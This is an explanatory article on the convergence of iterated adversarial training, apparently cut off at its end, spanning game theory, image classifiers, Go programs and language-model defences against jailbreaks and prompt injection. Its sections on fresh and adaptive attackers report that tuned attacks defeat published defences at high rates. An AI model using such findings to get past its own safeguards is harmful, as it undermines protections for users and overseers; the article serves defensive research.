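# Convergence of iterated adversarial training against a growing set of attackers

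## What is iterated adversarial training, and what would count as convergence?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model resist inputs designed to make it fail. A developer searches for such inputs, trains the model to handle them correctly, then searches again. Early work was on image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after changes to the picture too small for a person to notice. Developers now also use it on language models and programs that play the board game Go. For language models, the hostile inputs are jailbreaks (prompts a user writes to make a model break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions planted in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for someone else).

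Iterated adversarial training proceeds in rounds. Each round yields an attacker, meaning any procedure, policy or model that produces inputs meant to make the current model fail. The developer then trains the model, called the defender, to withstand that attacker. The attackers found so far form a pool, which grows with each round. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran nine such rounds on the Go program KataGo, hoping that repeated defence would eventually exhaust the possible attacks. The question of convergence is whether the process ever reaches that point, and how anyone would know.

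### The search and the update

The standard mathematical statement comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input such as an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $D$ is the distribution of these pairs. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ measures how badly the model does on an example. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the input, chosen from a set $S$ of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation is over the allowed changes and gives the highest loss the attacker can cause on each example. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst-case losses over the data, and the outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$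 to make that average small.

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large neural network, so training approximates both. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem. PGD starts from a random point near the original image, then repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back inside $S$ if it has left. The outer step is ordinary training on the altered images with their correct labels. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with seven PGD steps per image correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the figures were 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried.

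A low value of the formula is a guarantee against every change in $S$, not just the ones somebody tried. It doesn't cover changes outside $S$, and it is only as good as the inner search. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against an attack that takes a single large step and needs less compute. With large $\varepsilon$, those networks overfitted to the narrow family of images that the one-step attack produces and had no resistance to PGD, even though both attacks were allowed the same changes.

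The inner search is larger for Go programs and language models. Gradient steps on pixels can't find a persuasive email or a line of play that makes a Go program lose, so the attacker is often a separate model with its own long training run. In the Go experiment, the attack side used 18 times as much compute as the defence side. Attackers that take this much compute to train are worth keeping, so the next question is what to do with the old ones.

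### Four schedules

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that several classic procedures differ only in how much weight a learner puts on each opponent found so far.

The simplest schedule puts all the weight on the newest attacker. Game theorists call this iterated best response, where a best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent or a fixed mixture of opponents. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) analyse standard adversarial training as iterated best response in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. The schedule doesn't require storing earlier attackers, so only the defender's parameters can retain what it learned from them.

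A developer can instead keep every attacker and sample from the pool, giving each of the $K$ attackers weight $1/K$. This is fictitious play, and its drawback is that the defender does much of its training against attackers it already beats.

The developer can also calculate the weights by playing every stored defender against every stored attacker and solving the small game that the results define. The developer then trains against the resulting mixture. The double oracle algorithm does this with exact best responses, and policy space response oracles (PSRO) does it with learned ones.

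Finally, attacker and defender can train simultaneously, each against the other's current version. Each learner then has a moving target, and Lanctot and colleagues note that many learning algorithms lose their convergence guarantees in that situation. OpenAI nonetheless chose simultaneous training, against a population of defenders, for the attacker described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). Stability can also depend on the learning algorithm. According to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), earlier efforts to train attacking and defending language models together used the algorithms PPO and DPO but found GRPO, a popular alternative, unstable. The paper's own method is a version of GRPO.

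Real experiments don't always fit these categories neatly. In the Go work, each new defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Those new games resemble newest-only training, but the training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, so in effect the defender trained against the pool.

### A game with three defences and three attacks

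A toy game shows why the schedule matters. A developer chooses one of three defences and an attacker chooses one of three attacks, where defence $i$ fails only against attack $i$. The attacker's payoff is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it does not.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defence 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Defence 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, which makes this a zero-sum game. (In a general-sum game the payoffs need not cancel, and the guarantees weaken.)

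Suppose the developer now trains against only the newest attacker. The developer begins with defence 1, and the attacker's best response is attack 1. Defences 2 and 3 both stop attack 1 completely, and we assume the developer breaks the tie by taking the next number up, defence 2. The attacker moves to attack 2, the developer to defence 3, the attacker to attack 3, and the developer returns to defence 1. The sequence then repeats forever. A different tie-breaking rule could change the order but would not end the switching, because every defence has an attack that beats it and every attack has a defence that stops it. At the end of each round, the developer measures a success rate of zero for the attack just trained on, but the attacker's next attack succeeds 100% of the time.

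The developer does better with a mixed strategy, a probability distribution from which a player draws a strategy before playing. If each defence has probability one third, every attack succeeds one time in three. Any other mixture is less safe because it gives some defence a probability above one third, and the attacker can target that defence. Likewise, the attacker secures a success rate of one third against any defence by mixing the three attacks equally. If it uses any other mixture, the developer can hold it to a lower rate.

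The value of the game is therefore one third, meaning that the attacker can guarantee an expected payoff of at least one third and the defender can prevent it from getting more. The two uniform mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value if players can randomize over their strategies.

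Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, take each player's strategy, let the opponent play a best response to it, and record how far the player's result falls short of the game's value. They add up the shortfalls and divide by the number of players. In the toy game a developer who always uses defence 1 concedes a success rate of 1, which is 2/3 worse than the value. An attacker who always uses attack 1 gets nothing, a shortfall of 1/3. The sum is 1 and the exploitability 1/2. For the two uniform mixtures it is zero, as it is at any Nash equilibrium and nowhere else. (Some authors skip the division and use the word for the plain sum.)

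The one-in-three guarantee holds only if the attacker can't see which defence was drawn, though the attacker may know the probabilities. If the developer draws defence 2 once, releases it as a product and lets people probe it for as long as they like, attack 2 works every time. The min-max formula describes this harder case, because its inner maximisation chooses the attack with the parameters already known. The developer would rather have a fourth row in the table, a single defence that stops all three attacks. The toy game is built so that no such defence exists. One probably does exist in Go, since Tseng and colleagues observe that an amateur can fend off their attacks virtually every time, but this doesn't show that training can find it.

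### Three meanings of convergence

In the simplest sense, training converges when the model's parameters stop changing. Balcan and colleagues show that this can fail even for a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the input's features. Some features carry a signal so weak that the attacker can reverse it within its budget. The classifier cannot give such a feature a positive weight two rounds in a row, or a negative weight two rounds in a row. With enough such features, the parameters never settle, even though the game between classifier and attacker has a Nash equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

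A network's parameters can settle without the network being useful. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some converged to giving every image the same label, which made them hard to fool but useless as classifiers.

In a second sense, training converges when the mixture of strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium and exploitability falls towards zero. This can happen while the individual strategies keep changing. Under "no-regret" learning rules, a player's average result over time comes to match that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, recall the classical result that when both players follow such rules in a zero-sum game, their play averaged over time converges to equilibrium. Their play at each step may not converge. For a broad class of these rules, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou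 and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

In the toy game, too, a developer who cycles through defences 1, 2 and 3 uses each a third of the time, so the average over rounds approaches the equilibrium mixture, but the current defence still loses to the next attack. A developer who deploys only the last model therefore gains little from the average. To benefit, the developer would have to keep the old defenders and choose among them at random, or train one model that behaves like the mixture.

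In the third sense, the one a user of the system cares about, the process has converged when fresh attackers stop succeeding or take too much compute to train. A fresh attacker is one trained against the finished defender and never used in the defender's training. Tseng and colleagues measure the compute required as training-compute robustness, the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the defender at a chosen rate while using no more compute per move than the defender does. It is often easier to use as a fraction of the defender's training compute. For a 50% win rate, that fraction cannot exceed 1, because an attacker could always repeat the defender's training run and play the defender evenly.

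Exploitability doesn't measure how much computation an attacker needs to find a winning strategy. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats either every time, but finding the clever line may take an enormous search. A defender could therefore be far from equilibrium and still be safe against anyone with a realistic amount of computation. Conversely, a defender could be at equilibrium among the strategies in the pool and still be vulnerable to strategies nobody has found.

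### Known attackers and fresh ones

The toy game shows how a defence can succeed against known attackers and fail against new ones. Suppose the pool contains only attacks 1 and 2. Defence 3 always stops both, so the developer arrives at it either by sampling from the pool or by solving the game over the pool, and the measured attack success rate is zero. Attack 3 then works every time. A good optimiser should achieve a perfect score against the pool whether or not the defence works against attacks outside it.

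Something similar happened in Go. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against all the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, then won 81% of its games against that defender at a moderate search setting.

For language models, the fullest evidence is from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the 12 had trained a model on a prepared collection of attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard test of AI agents and 96% once the attacker could search against it. These three are not examples of iterated training, because their designers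 fixed the attacks in advance. Nasr and colleagues draw the same contrast. In their reading of the image literature, adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks inside the training loop, and then only for the space of attacks it searched. That is an argument for iterating, though the limits of the min-max formula still apply.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller gap of the same kind when it compared fixed and adaptive attacks on defences for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks, including MetaSecAlign. The paper attributes this partly to adversarial training on examples that cover too few attack strategies.

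Testing with fresh attackers is therefore necessary. One success is enough to show that the defender is vulnerable, but a failure is much weaker evidence because the attacker may simply have been poor. For the same reason, a measured training-compute robustness is only an upper bound, since someone may later find an attack that takes less compute to train. On a subset of the cases that Nasr and colleagues studied, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, so automated testing alone can make a defence look much safer than it is.

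Timbers and colleagues used poker to measure how far a trained attacker falls short of the best possible response when that response is known. They trained the attacker against a player who calls every bet, which is about as simple as a poker opponent can be. The best possible response wins 2.33 big blinds per game (the big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes). The trained attacker won 1.61, and a hand-built poker heuristic won 2.31.

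## Does training against only the newest attacker converge?

Training against only the newest attacker does not always converge. Balcan and colleagues studied a linear classifier simple enough to show exactly why its weights may never settle and why training fails to reach the robust equilibrium.

### A weight that keeps changing sign

Each input is a list of features $x_1,\dots,x_d$ with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum $w^{\top}x$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Balcan and colleagues assume that feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in the positive class and $-\mu_i$ in the negative class, and that the features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The loss is that of a support vector machine:

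$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

The first term penalises any input that is not on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1. The second penalises large weights, with strength $\lambda$. The attacker wants this quantity high and the developer wants it low, so the game is zero-sum.

A feature is robust if its mean is more than $\varepsilon$ from zero. Otherwise it is non-robust, and the attacker can push its mean to zero or beyond. Non-robust features can still be useful on clean data, because thousands of weak signals together may identify the class almost perfectly.

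In each round, the attacker picks the shift that most harms the performance of the classifier with its current weights. For inputs in the positive class, it lowers every feature with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and raises every feature with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. It does the opposite for inputs in the negative class. Within a round, the shift depends only on the label, so all inputs in a class move by the same amount towards the other class. The developer then finds the best weights for the shifted data, treating the shift as fixed.

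Take one feature with mean 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, and follow the positive class:

| Round | Weight before the attack | Attacker's shift | Mean after the attack | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | −0.3 | −0.2 | negative |
| 2 | negative | +0.3 | 0.4 | positive |
| 3 | positive | −0.3 | −0.2 | negative |

Every attack starts from the clean mean of 0.1, so nothing from earlier rounds carries over. After the first attack the feature points to the wrong class, and the developer learns to read it backwards. The next attack exploits exactly that. The weight on any non-robust feature likewise switches sign or drops to zero, so it changes by at least its own size each round:

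$$\lVert w^{(t+1)} - w^{(t)}\rVert_2^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{|\mu_i|<\varepsilon} \big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2$$

The weights could still settle if those on the non-robust features shrank to zero. To rule this out, Balcan and colleagues construct a family of datasets with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and the opposite label otherwise. The weak features have means $\mu_j$ between 0 and $\varepsilon$ and can follow any distribution with bounded variance.

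The proof requires a budget more than twice the mean of each weak feature. An attack then leaves the feature's mean further from zero than it was on clean data, as in the first row of the table, where 0.1 became −0.2. To a developer who treats the attack as fixed, the feature now looks more informative than before. The strong feature must also be unreliable enough. In simplified form, the condition is

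$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\lVert\mu'\rVert_2} + \frac{\lambda}{2\lVert\mu'\rVert_2^2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\,\sigma_{\max}$$

where $\mu'$ collects the weak means and $\sigma_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the features' standard deviations. Adding weak features makes $\lVert\mu'\rVert_2$ larger and the terms in the bracket smaller. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the last term. With enough weak features and a large enough $\lambda$, the condition holds, and in every round the weak features carry at least this share of the total squared weight:

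$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\sum_j(\mu_j+\varepsilon)^2}$$

The length of the weight vector also stays above a fixed minimum, so the weak weights can't shrink to zero. Since they also keep changing sign, training never converges.

### The equilibrium that training misses

In the equilibrium, the attacker still uses its whole budget on robust features, but it shifts each non-robust feature by exactly enough to bring its mean to zero. In the example, it subtracts 0.1 instead of 0.3. A linear classifier then can't use the feature to predict the class, so the developer's best weight for it is zero. With that weight at zero, no shift of the feature changes the loss, so the attacker can't gain by choosing a different shift. Balcan and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium of this game puts zero weight on the non-robust features, and that all equilibria share the same classifier.

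Alternating training doesn't find this equilibrium because the attacker uses its whole budget whenever a weight isn't zero. Training that started at the equilibrium would also leave it. The worst-case shift depends on the sign of the weight, which is zero when the weight is zero, so the attacker wouldn't shift the feature. The feature's mean would return to 0.1, the developer would give it a positive weight, and the switching would begin.

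A different calculation does reach the robust classifier. For a linear model the worst-case shift has an exact formula, so the developer can substitute it into the loss and minimise the result:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}x + \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training. In the example, a positive weight $w$ adds $0.1w$ to the average margin but lets the attacker remove $0.3w$. A negative weight loses $0.1|w|$ on clean data and another $0.3|w|$ to the attack. The best weight is therefore zero. The developer now chooses weights knowing that the attack will change with them, whereas in alternating training the developer assumes the attack will stay fixed. The objective is also convex, so any local minimum is a global one,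 and gradient methods with suitably shrinking steps converge to its minimum.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contains a similar theorem for a different simple model. Minimising the worst-case loss gives one feature a positive weight at small budgets but zero weight once the budget passes a threshold, while another feature's weight stays positive throughout.

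Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with optimal adversarial training on synthetic data with 2,000 features. The strong feature was right 70% of the time, the weak features had means of 0.01, and the attack budget was 0.02. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Optimal adversarial training scored 70% on both, the accuracy of the strong feature alone.

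They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, with a budget of 64/255 of the pixel range. By the tenth round, robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) was around 80% for optimal adversarial training and 20% for alternating training. The weights moved almost three times as much from one round to the next under alternating training. At a budget of 96/255, the robust accuracies were about 50% and 0%, respectively, and at 128/255 both were 0%.

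### One gradient step at a time

In the MNIST experiment, the developer took five gradient steps against each attack. Balcan and colleagues then varied that number and found that alternating training produced a less robust classifier when the developer took more steps. With one step, the two procedures had similar robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of alternating training was 10% lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20% lower with three.

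By Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, wherever the worst-case loss has a gradient, that gradient equals the gradient of the ordinary loss on the current worst-case inputs. One training step against a fresh attack is therefore a step down the worst-case loss, but a second step against the same attack is not, because the first step changed the weights and left the attack out of date. So it matters a good deal how often the attacker responds, and the proof that the weights never settle applies to a developer who trains to completion before the attacker responds.

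Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, analyse the one-step version for another linear classifier, logistic regression, with a constant step size. They assume that some linear classifier gets every training example right under every allowed attack. The synthetic data above do not meet this assumption, since the only robust feature is wrong 30% of the time. Under the assumption, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the one with the largest margin under attack, whatever the step size. Convergence is extremely slow, with the error shrinking like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Feng and Paudice also give a two-point dataset on which training converges no faster than this.

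No fixed number of steps is enough for every dataset, either. For any sufficiently large number of steps $T$, they construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed constant after $T$ steps, for every possible step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss goes up infinitely often. The cause resembles the sign changes in the table. The dataset has one large coordinate and many small ones, each below the attacker's budget, and the weights on the small ones oscillate around zero. Together, these weights raise the loss more than progress on the large coordinate lowers it. The construction is artificial, though, and needs 16 trillion small coordinates for $T=1{,}000$. On a fixed dataset that meets the assumption, the loss does eventually go to zero.

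### Can a single model be an equilibrium?

The equilibrium in the linear game is *pure*, meaning it consists of one fixed classifier and one fixed attack. The three-by-three game had only a mixed equilibrium. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proved that a much richer game has no pure equilibrium either. In that game, the developer can choose any two-class classifier that takes the sign of a continuous function. The attacker can move each input by up to a fixed distance, but incurs a penalty that depends on either the share of inputs it moves or the average distance.

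Because of the penalty, the attacker moves an input only if doing so changes the classifier's answer. It therefore moves inputs near the decision boundary onto or across it. The strip they came from now contains almost none of the class the classifier predicts there, so the developer's best response is to relabel the strip, after which the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues show that this happens with any classifier, so no pair of fixed strategies is stable.

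Pinot and colleagues' proof fails without the penalty, and they give a counterexample. In it, two classes have bell-shaped distributions on a line. The attacker moves every input the full allowed distance towards the boundary, the best boundary stays where it was, and neither side can improve. They regard this equilibrium as pathological because the attacker moves inputs even when that can't change the outcome.

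The equilibrium of Balcan and colleagues also depends on the attacker facing no penalty for perturbing the input. Their attacker shifts a feature by 0.1 even though the classifier gives that feature zero weight. If the shift carried any penalty, the attacker would leave the feature alone and the developer would start using it again. Which assumption is better depends on the application. An attack algorithm inside a training loop perturbs every image without penalty, which fits Balcan and colleagues. A real attacker who must pay for queries or avoid detection is closer to the one in Pinot and colleagues.

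If no single classifier is stable, the developer might do better by choosing among several at random. Pinot and colleagues prove that in their game, for any single classifier, some such mixture does better. To build one, they find the best attack on a classifier, train a second classifier on the attacked data, and pick between the two at random for each input. On CIFAR-10 the mixture was 55% accurate under an attack designed for it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 83% to 80%. The 55% may be too high, because Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that later work found existing methods for building such mixtures more vulnerable than first claimed.

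*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides randomise and drops the penalty. In its introductory example, half of the inputs sit at 0 with the label $-1$, and the other half are split equally between $-1$ and $1$ with the label $+1$. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier outputs $+1$ only to the left of $-1/2$, and the other only to the right of $1/2$. Under attack, either classifier alone is wrong on every input. If the developer tosses a coin to choose between them, the error rate falls to 3/4, because moving an input at 0 to the left or to the right fools only one of the two classifiers. The attacker has to toss a coin as well, because if those inputs always moved to the right, the developer could switch to the first classifier and reduce the error rate to 1/2.

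Their general theorem covers any bounded, non-negative loss that meets a mild continuity condition, including the error rate of ordinary neural networks. If the developer can choose any probability distribution over models, and the attacker can move each input at random within its budget, the value of the game is the same whoever commits first. The attacker has an optimal strategy, but the developer may only be able to get as close to optimal as it likes without reaching it, so the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria.

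The developer in the example needs to toss a coin only because there are just two classifiers to choose from. A classifier that always answers $-1$ is wrong on half of the inputs whatever the attacker does, which is lower than the mixture's error rate of 3/4. It forms a pure equilibrium with the attack that moves everything to 0, since no classifier can then have an error rate below 1/2. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that a pure equilibrium exists for two-class problems in general when the developer can use any decision region and the attacker faces no penalty for moving inputs. With a small penalty, the pure equilibrium in the example disappears. An attacker facing a classifier that always answers $-1$ gains nothing from moving inputs, so it leaves the data alone. The developer then switches to a classifier that separates the clean data perfectly, which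 gives the attacker a reason to move inputs again.

The results differ because of two assumptions, one about whether the attacker is penalised for pointless moves and the other about how many classifiers the developer can choose from. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) works out the effect of the second. A mixture's error under attack equals the average error of its members minus the average "matching penny gap" over the inputs. At each input, the gap is the share of members that the attacker could fool separately minus the largest share it could fool with a single change. In the example, the members' average error is 1. The gap is 1/2 at the inputs at 0, which make up half of the data, and zero elsewhere, so the mixture's error is $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$. Randomising beats the best available classifier only if the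 average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error and that classifier's error.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that for every two-class mixture there is a single classifier that does at least as well. It answers $+1$ only where the mixture does so with a probability above some threshold. With a threshold of one half, the mixture in the example becomes the classifier that always answers $-1$. But the new classifier may lie outside the family the developer can train, so a developer with a fixed network architecture might still gain from randomising. Most of this theory is limited to two classes, though *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) begins to extend it to more.

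None of these existence theorems implies that training against the newest attacker will find the equilibrium. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that provably approaches a mixed equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ in training time $T$. But the attacker in this method responds to an average of all the developer's past mixtures, and the proof is for an idealised, continuous-time version of the algorithm.

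### From linear models to deep networks

The proof that weights keep changing sign does not carry over to deep networks, because it requires a formula for the worst-case shift and finding the exact optimum each round, and neither is available for a deep network. The guarantee for minimising the worst-case loss does not carry over either, because that loss is no longer convex. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states more generally that alternating gradient steps between neural networks can cycle, or converge to points with no equilibrium guarantee.

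The limited evidence suggests that ordinary adversarial training of deep networks behaves more like the convergent linear procedure. Image networks usually take one gradient step per batch of freshly attacked images, so the attack is rarely far out of date. The models in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) systematically dropped their non-robust features during adversarial training, as expected from the linear equilibrium. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves a similar result for a network trained on simplified data. When the training set contains no examples that are unlearnable for the network, at least one of its filters aligns with the true signal, the weight on that signal never decreases, and the error under attack approaches zero on both training and test data. These conditions are favourable, and the theorem provides little information about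 data where most of the useful signal is non-robust.

Feng and Paudice also ran experiments on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of network, including a vision transformer. They tracked sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. In standard training, sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and hovers there. In adversarial training it rose, then oscillated and drifted downwards. When they replaced the attacks with random perturbations, sharpness followed the standard pattern, so the attacks seem to cause the difference. A flatter loss makes gradient descent more stable, but it doesn't show that the weights settle or that the network resists new attacks.

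The linear result applies more closely when the attacker is a trained model, because each side may then finish a long training run before the other responds. That schedule failed in the linear case. Bagunu (2026), in *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping–Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution*, tested it in a small simulation. In BB84, two parties share a secret key through quantum signals, and eavesdropping causes errors that they can detect. An eavesdropper learned when to intercept signals, a detector learned when to raise the alarm, and the two took turns training for twenty rounds. After each round, Bagunu trained a fresh eavesdropper against the current detector. The fresh eavesdroppers' success kept swinging from round to round, and at intermediate levels of channel noise the swings were as large in the second half of the run as in the first.

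Swings like these can occur even when only one side is training. Bagunu also froze the detector and repeatedly retrained the eavesdropper against it, then did the same with the roles reversed. The results varied by about as much as they had in the real contest, so much of the movement there could be ordinary randomness in training. The tendency for a high round to be followed by a low one, which real back-and-forth would produce, was statistically significant only at intermediate noise. A defender's good result in a single round may therefore be luck, and any claim that a sequence of attackers and defenders is cycling needs the same control.

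## Does keeping every past attacker guarantee convergence, and how quickly?

Keeping every past attacker guarantees convergence in a zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, as long as the developer weights the old attackers suitably and every new strategy is an exact best response. This guarantee puts no useful limit on the number of rounds, which can range from a few dozen to more than anyone could run, depending on the game. Best responses in adversarial training are also rarely exact, because each comes from a training run that may miss the best attack.

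### Equal weight for every past round

The oldest method is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, each player chooses a best response to how often the opponent has used each strategy so far, so an attack used in ten of forty rounds gets a weight of one quarter. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria in every zero-sum game.

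The players' current strategies need not converge. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, follow two players through rock-paper-scissors from a particular start. Both players repeat one action for a while, then switch to the next, and each run is one round longer than the last. After $t$ rounds the current run is about $\sqrt{2t}$ rounds long, which is 141 rounds out of 10,000 or 1,414 out of a million. Its share of the history shrinks, so the frequencies of the three actions settle at one third each. But an opponent who faces the current strategy instead of the average can beat it hundreds of times in a row.

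Even the frequencies may keep drifting if the game has many equilibria. Suppose a developer has three defences and the attacker has two attacks. Attack 1 always beats defence 1, attack 2 always beats defence 2, and defence 3 lets either attack through a quarter of the time. At equilibrium, the developer always uses defence 3, and the attacker can use any mixture that gives each attack a probability between one quarter and three quarters. Moon (2026) proved in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in games of this kind the attacker's frequencies never settle on one mixture, however the players break ties. The mix of attacks keeps changing even as exploitability falls to zero, so a developer can't wait for it to stabilise before ending training.

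In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that exploitability falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and the question stayed open for decades. The answer depends on how ties are broken, including in the three-by-three game from the first section. Daskalakis and Pan showed in 2014 that the rate in that game can be as slow as $t^{-1/3}$ if an adversary breaks the ties. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono later showed that the rate there is $1/\sqrt{t}$ if each player always breaks ties in the same order.

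Karlin's conjecture can fail even when ties play no part. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first step and the rate is still $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy and colleagues then built a game with a rate of $t^{-1/k}$ for every whole number $k$ from 2 upwards, again with no ties after the first step, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The rate can be $t^{-1/4}$ with 20 strategies per player and $t^{-1/8}$ with 76. At a rate of $t^{-1/8}$, halving the exploitability takes 256 times as many rounds.

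These games are carefully engineered, and nobody has shown that adversarial training resembles them. But even Karlin's rate would be slow when each round is a long training run. At that rate, cutting exploitability from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many rounds, and the Go experiment had only nine.

### Spreading the weight

In fictitious play, a player switches completely to whichever strategy has the best record, however small its lead, whereas no-regret learning rules make the change gradually. Regret is a player's total loss after $T$ rounds minus the total loss of the best single strategy in hindsight. Under no-regret rules, regret divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows.

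The standard example is multiplicative weights. The player gives each strategy a weight, plays it with probability proportional to that weight, and after each round multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss the strategy would have had and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. The player therefore chooses a strategy with a bad record less often but doesn't drop it immediately. With $K$ strategies, losses between −1 and 1 and a suitable $\eta$, regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$.

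The classical result that average play converges to equilibrium when both players follow such rules has a short proof. Let $A$ be the table of attacker's payoffs, with defences as rows and attacks as columns. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the defender's and attacker's mixtures in round $t$, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$. The two regrets are

$$R_D=\sum_t p_t^{\top}Aq_t-T\min_i (A\bar q)_i,\qquad R_A=T\max_j(\bar p^{\top}A)_j-\sum_t p_t^{\top}Aq_t .$$

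The total payoff appears once with each sign, because one player's loss is the other's gain. Adding the regrets cancels it:

$$\frac{R_D+R_A}{T}=\max_j(\bar p^{\top}A)_j-\min_i (A\bar q)_i .$$

The first term on the right is the most any attack achieves against the average defender, and the second is the least the average attacker achieves against any defence. Their difference is the exploitability of the two averages, without the division by two that some definitions include. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) uses this relation to turn bounds on regret into bounds on exploitability.

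With three strategies per player, multiplicative weights guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.03 after 10,000 rounds. With a million strategies per player, the bound is still only 0.11, because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. This smoother rule gives the developer a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every finite zero-sum game, while fictitious play achieves that rate only in some. But the current mixtures can still cycle.

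The difficulty is that the player must know in each round how every strategy would have done. Nobody can list every possible jailbreak or every line of play in Go, let alone score them all. A practical method has to work with the strategies found so far and keep looking for new ones.

### Double oracle, step by step

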